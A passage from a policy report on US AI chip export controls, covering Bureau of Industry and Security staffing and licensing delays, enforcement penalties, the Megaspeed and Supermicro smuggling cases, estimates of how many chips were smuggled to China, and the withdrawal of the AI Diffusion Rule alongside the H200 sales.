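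Dorsey also dated BIS's computer systems to 2006 and 2008, with some updates since. This too comes from a commentary, but other evidence suggests that the systems need work. GAO found that BIS kept licence application information in several classified and unclassified systems, and that reviewing officials at the Defense, Energy and State departments could not readily see all of it. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 would authorise $25 million a year for modern applications and systems at BIS.

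Better software could make up for some of the missing staff, for example by replacing the spreadsheets that specialists used for choosing inspection targets. If an officer can make only a few visits, a program that finds the most suspicious shipments may help more than a second officer with a poor list.

The headline figure for staff losses, roughly 20 per cent, covers the whole Commerce Department, so it is weak evidence about BIS. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited it from a GAO report in a July 2026 letter to Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about delays and departures (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also asked BIS how many of its own employees had left since January 2025. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, blamed much of the dysfunction on the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career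 staff", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). Both critics belong to the opposition party, and neither gave a turnover rate for BIS.

The licence delays are better documented. Warren, citing BIS's annual reports among other sources, put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Dorsey gives about 43 days for fiscal 2023, which would make the increase smaller but still large. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20 per cent below its average for 2019 to 2023. The export lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, also describe prolonged delays, which they say have caused lost sales and disrupted supply chains.

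A shortage of reviewers may not be the main cause of the queue. The number of licensing posts was almost the same in 2024 as in 2013, yet output in 2025 was well below its earlier average. Warren cites reports that Kessler was holding up applications to examine the documents personally, and that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely, although the law requires it to resolve them or refer them to the president within 90 days. If those reports are right, more staff would not shorten the queue much.

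The budget request does little for licensing. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) notes that the request never mentions the licensing backlog. The 38 engineers would make licensing determinations, but mainly to support enforcement cases. The licensing workload is also growing. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Slow licensing can weaken support for the controls, because an exporter who waits months to make a lawful sale has good reason to lobby against them.

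BIS added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023, but Warren wrote that it had added none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. She cited a report that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. Since officials had apparently already identified the companies, the halt looks more like a decision at the top than a result of too few staff, and hiring more investigators would not fix that. People have also accused senior officials of interfering with particular investigations.

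### What the penalties measure

Kessler cited the rise in penalties as evidence that enforcement had improved. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. David Peters, who heads Export Enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that the unit had generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution in fiscal 2025, or about $278 million in total. The totals may differ because Kessler was using calendar years or counting different things.

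The increase is large on either total, but extra staff can hardly explain it, because the enforcement unit's funding only rose from $86 million in fiscal 2024 to $87 million in fiscal 2025. Kessler attributes the increase to tougher policy, which is probably part of the explanation. The timing of a few big cases is another part, since companies often settle years after the sales in question. A single $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems makes up 29 per cent of the 2025 total.

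The 2026 figures depend even more on one company. Sheppard Mullin reports that BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, including $252 million on Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters said that Applied Materials received the maximum, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million. Peters also called it the second-largest penalty of its kind, so BIS had imposed a larger one in some earlier year. A comparison covering more years might show a less dramatic rise than the one between 2024 and 2025.

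None of the three large settlements that Kessler named concerned AI chips. Applied Materials had illegally exported chipmaking equipment, and Cadence had exported chip-design software. The third, a $36 million settlement with Bosch, involved microelectronics and automotive software. The first two cases matter for AI because a country needs equipment and design software to make its own chips, but they show little about how often BIS catches someone smuggling finished Nvidia processors.

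Most of the AI chip cases are criminal. Peters mentioned indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida, and Kessler mentioned an indictment of three people accused of a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. An indictment adds nothing to the penalty total unless the case later leads to a fine. Even successful cases may bring in little, because a smuggler can use a shell company and abandon it, whereas Applied Materials has an address, an American business to protect and the money to pay.

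Total penalties therefore mainly measure how much BIS collects from established companies. They can rise because BIS finds violations more effectively, because it demands more for each one, or because companies commit more of them. If the controls deterred everybody, the total would be zero. A better test of chip enforcement would be the share of restricted chips that still reach forbidden buyers, but that requires estimating smuggling, which is much harder than adding up fines.

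Officials are using penalties to justify the budget. Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in between three and ten times their cost in fines each year. The fiscal 2025 receipts were about 3.2 times the unit's funding, near the low end of that range. But in 2024, when the budget was almost the same size, the unit brought in $16 million, less than a fifth of its funding. New agents might also bring in less than the existing ones, who have presumably already pursued many of the most promising cases. And an agency that has to pay for itself may prefer to pursue a large company that will settle rather than a smuggler whose case will take years and bring in nothing, even when the smuggler is doing more harm.

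Fines may still deter violations, since a chip distributor that reads about a $252 million penalty may check its next customer more carefully. Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum, and compared the $374,000 figure with about $1.2 million under the rules for arms exports. Raising it to that level would matter little for bulk shipments of AI chips, because an illegal shipment worth more than $600,000 already carries a potential fine above $1.2 million.

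### What to do with too few investigators

People can draw opposite conclusions from these shortages. One is that BIS should concentrate on the few goods that matter most. Peters told the subcommittee that the unit had already adapted by "focusing on priority areas of enforcement", though its resources were still "spread thin". AI chips are a natural priority because they are few in number and dangerous mainly in bulk. A team that handled only large chip shipments could learn who the usual buyers and resellers were, and might investigate a useful share of the suspicious shipments. If the same team covered every dual-use product, it would see only a few cases of each kind.

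If BIS concentrated on AI-related exports, it would have to neglect others. The most obvious candidates are cheap electronics and firearms, but Russian weapons can use cheap electronics, so the government has strong reasons to stop those exports too. BIS also cannot safely narrow its attention to finished chips. If it had ignored equipment and design software, it would have missed the Applied Materials and Cadence cases, and enough such exports could eventually let China replace the chips that the United States withholds. A sensible priority list would therefore include AI chips, the machines that make them and the software used to design them, which together are still a small part of what BIS regulates.

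The other conclusion is that a government should rely more on levers that other bodies enforce. An AI regulator could check developers' safety tests, and a health agency could oversee the screening of DNA orders. Each would have its own staff and budget, so a backlog at BIS would not stop its work. Dividing enforcement this way also protects against poor decisions by BIS's leaders. When they stop adding companies to the Entity List, every control that depends on the list becomes weaker, but developers would still have to test their models.

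Some alternatives to controlling chip sales don't reduce BIS's workload. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Controlling cloud access is a different lever from controlling chip sales, but BIS has to enforce both. If Congress adds cloud checks without adding staff to BIS, its current staff will have more work.

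Export investigators cannot simply start auditing AI companies, which makes it hard to move effort from chips to developers. BIS's special agents have the legal authority to investigate breaches of export rules. They trace shipments, follow payments and prepare cases for prosecutors. Auditing a developer means testing a model, checking how well the company protects the model's weights and judging whether its safety report is accurate. Few export investigators have those skills, and export law gives them no general power to decide whether a model is safe. Congress also funds each agency separately, so dropping chip investigations at BIS would not give an AI regulator more auditors.

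Enforcing chip controls and enforcing duties on developers mostly require different people, which answers the common worry that the second will draw staff from the first. The two compete most for resources that either could use, such as new money, time in Congress, the attention of senior officials and engineers who understand AI hardware. BIS's existing investigators should therefore probably concentrate on chips and the means of making them, whatever a government decides about developers, but it is harder to decide where the next appropriation should go.

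The choice between governing AI mainly through chips and governing it through many levers depends partly on whether staff are what BIS lacks most. Carson (2026), the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to fund the request in full, arguing that enforcement protects much larger private and public investments in technology. The case for funding is strong where agents have good leads but no time to follow them, and 26 cases per agent suggests that many are in that position. It is weaker where the obstacle is that nobody will sign a licence or that senior officials will not put a company on a list.

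BIS can also get help from outside the agency. The Justice Department prosecutes its criminal cases, and allied governments can watch their own ports. Companies that sell chips are often the first to notice a strange order, and a tip from one of them may save weeks of investigation. Yet *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it emphasizes enforcement more. Restoring training and guidance for exporters would probably cost far less than 290 agents. Technical checks, such as chips that can confirm their own location, might eventually make some visits unnecessary too, although officials would still have to investigate when a chip turned up in the wrong place.

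## Megaspeed and the stalled investigations into chip smuggling

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia systems, and US officials suspect that it sent some of them on to China. Commerce Department investigators noticed the company in 2024, but BIS did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. The case tests whether officials can detect large chip purchases in practice, and whether one department's failure can disable the whole system.

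### What Megaspeed bought and what officials did

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press figures that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reproduces. Running that many H100s would take about 170 megawatts before cooling, so a buyer this large should be easy to notice. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials saw a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

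The Department of Justice (2026) published a chronology of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

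Little happened in public for more than a year. The press had reported on the American and Singaporean investigations by October 2025, the date of OECD's *US and Singapore Investigate Megaspeed* (2025). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and that there were no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026. That month, news of an undisclosed relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case a political scandal.

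On 23 November, BIS finally put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred.

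Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the Megaspeed listing would stop chip sales at all, noting that BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made products. BIS replied that its existing rules for advanced computing already cover chips made abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

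### What is established and what is not

The purchases, the inspection and the listing are documented, but nobody has shown publicly that a Megaspeed chip reached China. The main evidence for diversion is that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The gap is more than a third of the total imported and is hard to explain as careless counting. But some of the missing processors may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch AI's calculations include the possibility that none of them went to China.

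Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could resolve much of the uncertainty if the firm matched individual machines against Nvidia's sales records and published the result. But it is odd that one is still needed, since BIS agents inspected the company in June 2025. Seventeen months later, the public still did not know where more than a third of its processors were.

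C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, describes a web of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China. Sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence, so some sales to Megaspeed could have broken the rules even if every processor stayed in a Malaysian data centre. An inspector could therefore find all 136,000 there without learning whether the sales were legal.

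Singapore is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that investigators had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis for prosecution. Her release does not clear Megaspeed under American rules, since an export can violate American law without violating Singapore's.

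### Nvidia's answer

Before the scandal, Jensen Huang played down the problem, saying that Nvidia's customers know diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying, so "they monitor themselves very carefully". Nellis reported that Warren and a Republican senator, Jim Banks, objected to such remarks in a letter to Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They wrote that news reports available at the time contradicted Huang, and asked Lutnick to determine whether Nvidia's statements had been materially false or misleading.

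Huang changed his position when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told senators he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

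A company can check its customers as the law requires, sell to one that looks legitimate and still lose track of the chips afterwards. If that is what happened, punishing Nvidia would not fix the problem, because the law required too little of sellers or left too much for BIS to check after delivery. The Justice Department official described the evidence so far, and the Megaspeed investigation is still open.

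Senators of both parties wanted to know about more than Nvidia's actions. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promises to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" and demands that Nvidia preserve its documents. Warren asks why the government allowed the sales.

### The server indictment

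Prosecutors have gone further in a different case. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Fortune (2026) identified the company, which the indictment does not charge. The co-founder and the broker were under arrest that day, and the Taiwan manager remained a fugitive.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants are presumed innocent. The buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, appears not to be Megaspeed.

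The case shows a weakness in the idea that chips are easy to count. Prosecutors say that the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to mislead Supermicro's compliance staff, and later set out some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. If so, an inspector could have found the right number of machines in the right building after the real ones were gone. Physical inspection works much better when the inspector can confirm that a machine runs and is the one the seller shipped.

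BIS did more here than in the Megaspeed case. It put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, and it investigated alongside the FBI. A hold needs much less evidence than a conviction and can stop further losses while prosecutors build their case.

### How many chips have reached China

Two large cases are little help in estimating the total, because the most successful smugglers haven't been caught. The first careful estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute. The researchers took order sizes and other details from reported cases and used a computer model to run through many possible combinations. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median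 of about 140,000.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a larger estimate covering 2024 and 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100, because newer processors do more work each. Its researchers approached the total from two directions:

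1. They listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for cases that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
2. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by a typical seller's volume, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use such sellers. This gave about 700,000.

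They combined the two, giving more weight to the first, and reached a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 and 3 per cent of the world's.

| Estimate | Years covered | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
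| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The brackets show each model's 90 per cent probability range. The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting sellers. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three.

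Epoch AI's first method depends most on a guess that journalists and officials have noticed about a quarter of the diverted compute. Its researchers chose that figure partly because investigators detect roughly the same share of tax evasion, but they accept that the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling if 10 per cent had been noticed as if 80 per cent had.

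The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of known cases, or 89 per cent. If Megaspeed's missing processors turned up in a warehouse, the total would fall to about 171,000.

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not rely on leaks or indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Large-scale smuggling could explain this gap of more than $3 billion, but customs records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country. The gap therefore supports the higher estimates of smuggling but does not prove them.

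Public documents reveal very little by comparison. C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth well under 1 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures.

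Chips are therefore less detectable than supporters of chip controls sometimes suggest. Officials noticed both buyers that spent billions, and could hardly have missed them. They are much worse at finding out where the chips went, and may miss most smaller sales. Several hundred thousand smuggled processors would make a serious difference to Chinese developers, even though American companies own far more.

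### Investigations that stopped inside Commerce

Better detection helps only if somebody acts on it. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (16 November 2026), former officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling, and described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) reported a more serious allegation, that interference from Lutnick and others in 2025 had frustrated investigators so much that they began taking cases to the FBI. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the CBS report that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped, and one former official said that "cases died inside Commerce."

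The Commerce Department's public defence is its joint statement with the Justice Department, issued on 17 November, between the two reports. In it, the departments credit Commerce with excellent work on Megaspeed, although they date the start of the investigation to 2024, before Lutnick took office. They also say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that export penalties have risen eighteen-fold. They do not mention interference. The penalties are a weak defence because the largest ones did not concern AI chips.

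President Trump gave a different defense of Lutnick, saying the secretary was being careful not to upset China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed Lutnick's department for the delay in listing Megaspeed. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," Bessent told CNBC, as ChinaTechNews.com reported.

CBS relies on former officials, who may have grievances or may have seen only part of a case. The Justice Department's request for a pause could innocently explain why the Megaspeed investigation stalled, since two agencies questioning the same witnesses can damage a prosecution. It would not easily explain why dozens of other cases stopped. It also does not explain why BIS waited to list the company, because the investigation had been public since October 2025 and a listing requires only a risk of diversion. Additions to the Entity List halted that same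 month, which also fits the former officials' account. Records of how many cases BIS opened, referred and closed each month would be better evidence than either side has offered. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

Going by the official chronology alone, Commerce already suspected Megaspeed in 2024, so a failure of detection did not cause the delay in acting against it. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly also bought from a server maker called Aivres, which Nvidia's decision did not bind. A listing, which binds every seller, came 17 months later. Extra investigators or chips that report their own location might have strengthened the case, but somebody still had to decide what to do with it. A Senate bill would have addressed that decision more directly by giving Commerce 30 days to make it.

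### What a second enforcer adds

If the CBS account is right, the FBI gave investigators a way around their own department. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning a second part can do the job when the first fails. It required no new lever, since both agencies were enforcing the same rules on the same chips. Some of the danger of relying on chip controls comes from having only one agency in charge. A government can reduce that part by involving a second agency, which is easier than adding controls on developers or cloud companies, as people who worry about this reliance often propose.

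The FBI can replace only part of what BIS does. It can investigate crimes, and prosecutors can bring charges, but neither can refuse an export licence or put a company on the Entity List. A hold or a listing can also stop the next shipment, while prosecution is slow. The charges against the Supermicro defendants came about ten months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe.

On paper, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, already decides which companies to list, as Bot Mutiny explains. But Bessent's complaint suggests that Commerce could hold up a listing even when other departments wanted it. A second agency provides redundancy only if it can act without the first one's consent.

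Even separate agencies can fail together if they depend on the same policy. A chip smuggling case against two men shows how this kind of correlated failure can happen. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, the former prosecutor Aaron Zelinsky says the government is "sending mixed messages" about how much the export controls matter. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases, suggests that prosecutors might have to call a Commerce licensing officer to explain the rules to the jury. Although the FBI can work around an obstructive Commerce official, it cannot easily do the same with a president who wants to sell chips to China.

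Foreign authorities are less exposed to American politics. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November 2026 that both countries were intensifying their investigations and that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 servers. Singapore had arrested three people in early 2025 over servers in transactions worth $390 million. But these governments enforce their own laws and may have little interest in punishing a sale that only the United States forbids.

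Private citizens could be another backup. CNAS recommended that Congress pay people who report export violations and let them sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of any penalty. An employee who knew chips were missing could then go to court even if BIS had dropped the case. Under existing fraud law, the Justice Department can ask judges to dismiss similar suits, so Congress would have to decide how much to limit that power.

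## The AI Diffusion Rule, the H200 sales and changes in US policy

Investigators can enforce a rule only while political leaders keep it in place. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued and abandoned its most ambitious rule on AI chips, licensed sales to China of two chips it had previously blocked, and suspended another export control during trade talks. Many members of Congress in both parties wanted tighter controls, so the reversals test whether political support is enough to keep a lever in place.

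### What the Diffusion Rule contained

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Earlier chip controls had mainly concerned China and a few other countries. The new rule covered the whole world and divided it into three tiers, as explained in *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington.

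| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit for their companies within tier 1 |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

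The limit for a tier 2 country was 49,901 H100-equivalents. Buyers of up to 1,699 only had to notify BIS, and these purchases did not count towards the limit. A tier 2 company that met strict security conditions and cut its supply-chain ties with China could install up to about 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. Because the limits were set in computing power, they allowed fewer chips as chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s would equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,000 GB300s.

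The caps reduced the need to trace every shipment, because a country that could import only a limited number of chips would have fewer to spare for resale to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, nearly three times the basic allowance for a tier 2 country. If the caps had applied from the start, a buyer of that size would have needed advance approval.

The rule also covered American cloud companies. A company that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and three quarters in tier 1 countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country. It also had to meet 19 requirements, including some on staff vetting, record-keeping and the disposal of old chips. The strictest required companies to limit how fast anyone could copy data out of their systems, so that a thief could not quickly take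 a finished model's weights. Companies also had to check their customers and tell the authorities when they trained an advanced model. Exporting the weights of the most advanced models required a licence, unless the developer had published them.

The AI Diffusion Rule covered chip sales, cloud access, developers' duties and model weights. Chatham House calls it the fullest expression of the idea that chips are a chokepoint. That description fits the caps, but the rest of the rule resembles the layered approach that Chatham House recommends.

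### How the whole rule fell

The caps upset countries the United States wanted as partners. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, to resent their place in tier 2. Malaysia stood to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and the American company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, probably enough to exceed the 7 per cent limit. CSIS also warned that tier 2 countries might develop their own technology to avoid depending on the United States. The exemption for published weights gave them a reason to choose open models, many of which come from China.

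BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not remove it from its regulations until 19 November 2026. In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem and was not "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS says in the removal notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it never enforced the rule.

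Morrison Foerster explain that the same notice restored older licence requirements for some groups of countries. It also added new requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, all of which had been in tier 2. After 18 months without the caps, the administration had therefore decided that some of the same countries needed monitoring. Kessler's agency may not have led the change, since BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule.

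The AI Diffusion Rule combined caps on chip exports with security conditions to protect model weights from theft. Malaysia's complaint about its quota was no reason to drop the security conditions, but both measures were in the same regulation, and the Trump administration discarded both. A government risks this kind of correlated failure when it puts several levers into one legal instrument. If the Biden administration had issued the security conditions separately, a successor who disliked the caps could have dropped only the caps.

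Separate rules might not have survived either. Trump had already revoked the 2023 executive order on developers' reports, which had nothing to do with Malaysia's quota. A president who objects to four regulations can withdraw four almost as easily as one, so splitting them up protects only the parts that the next administration does not object to. An act of Congress would protect the others better, but it takes far more political capital to pass, and an outgoing administration has little left. The timing also hurt the Diffusion Rule because companies had no time to spend money on complying with it, so few of them had any reason to defend it.

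### Selling the H20 and the H200 to China

While BIS was dropping the global caps, the administration also changed its policy on direct sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker processor, to comply with earlier export limits. The government restricted its sale in April 2025, then began licensing it to approved Chinese buyers in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds from such sales. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025).

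Fortune (2025) reported that Kress thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political tensions eased. Sales were about $50 million, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The American licences were therefore not enough to create much business.

The H200 is a much stronger chip, with the same processing power as an H100 and more memory. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in autumn 2025, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the US government began to judge licence applications one by one, subject to security conditions. This followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

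The payment also changed, from a share of the proceeds to the 25 per cent tariff on chips entering the United States for inspection. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had no commercial reason to send the chips through the United States, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but that the detour let the government collect the money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government preferred to tax the chips as imports.

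Deliveries were slow. Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any chips. In July Kessler said "very few" had shipped. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 chips they could each buy under their American licences (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)).

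Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data-centre products. On 17 November Kress, who was briefly running the company after Huang resigned, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She did not explain why. The smuggling scandal had made the sales embarrassing, and Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls the same day. But China was also limiting imports, which may have been a sufficient reason to stop.

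Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect domestic chipmakers. Reuters, as carried by AsiaOne, reported that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $25,000 each, the price CSIS assumed for an H100, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, more than six times the licensed sales in the latest quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked all the sales, some of the chips came from elsewhere, or the number is too high.

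If the stock of chips in Hong Kong is real, the United States has little control over what happens to it. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have already left the area that the rules protect, and stopping new shipments does not bring them back.

A licensing decision can allow China more compute than investigators could have kept out by catching every smuggler for two years. If each of the ten companies could buy 100,000 chips, Commerce had approved the sale of up to a million H200s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute diverted to China in 2024 and 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s.

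### The arguments over the sales

Huang argued that refusing to sell would hand China's market to Chinese chipmakers. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country". He also dismissed worries about military use as overblown, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The administration had similar commercial aims. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes it as trying to protect national security while keeping American companies dominant in the global AI market. The White House also said the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad, and called its own controls the most rigorous in modern history.

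The government also earned money from a 25 per cent tariff, which would bring in about $600 million on $2.4 billion of chips if customs valued them at their sale price. That is twice the annual budget that Kessler requested for Export Enforcement. The tariff gives the government a financial interest in sales that its own agency exists to restrict.

Critics answered that China would get computing power it could not yet make in quantity. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Warren objected to how the decision was made, and said Congress should set the policy through legislation instead of leaving it to talks with China that included technology executives.

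Republicans complained as well. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga attacked guidance that BIS had issued in May about Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. He thought the guidance let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies keep chips they might have obtained through a loophole. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called his answer "unacceptable".

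Beijing's import limits complicate the arguments both for and against the sales. Chinese officials apparently agree with Huang that American chips would hold back Chinese chipmakers, and kept most of the chips out for that reason. Washington therefore cannot keep China dependent on Nvidia just by offering to sell. The critics were right that the licences allowed a very large transfer, but the transfer was smaller than they feared, mainly because Beijing limited imports. Chinese officials could lift those limits when their companies run short of compute.

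### Export controls in the trade talks

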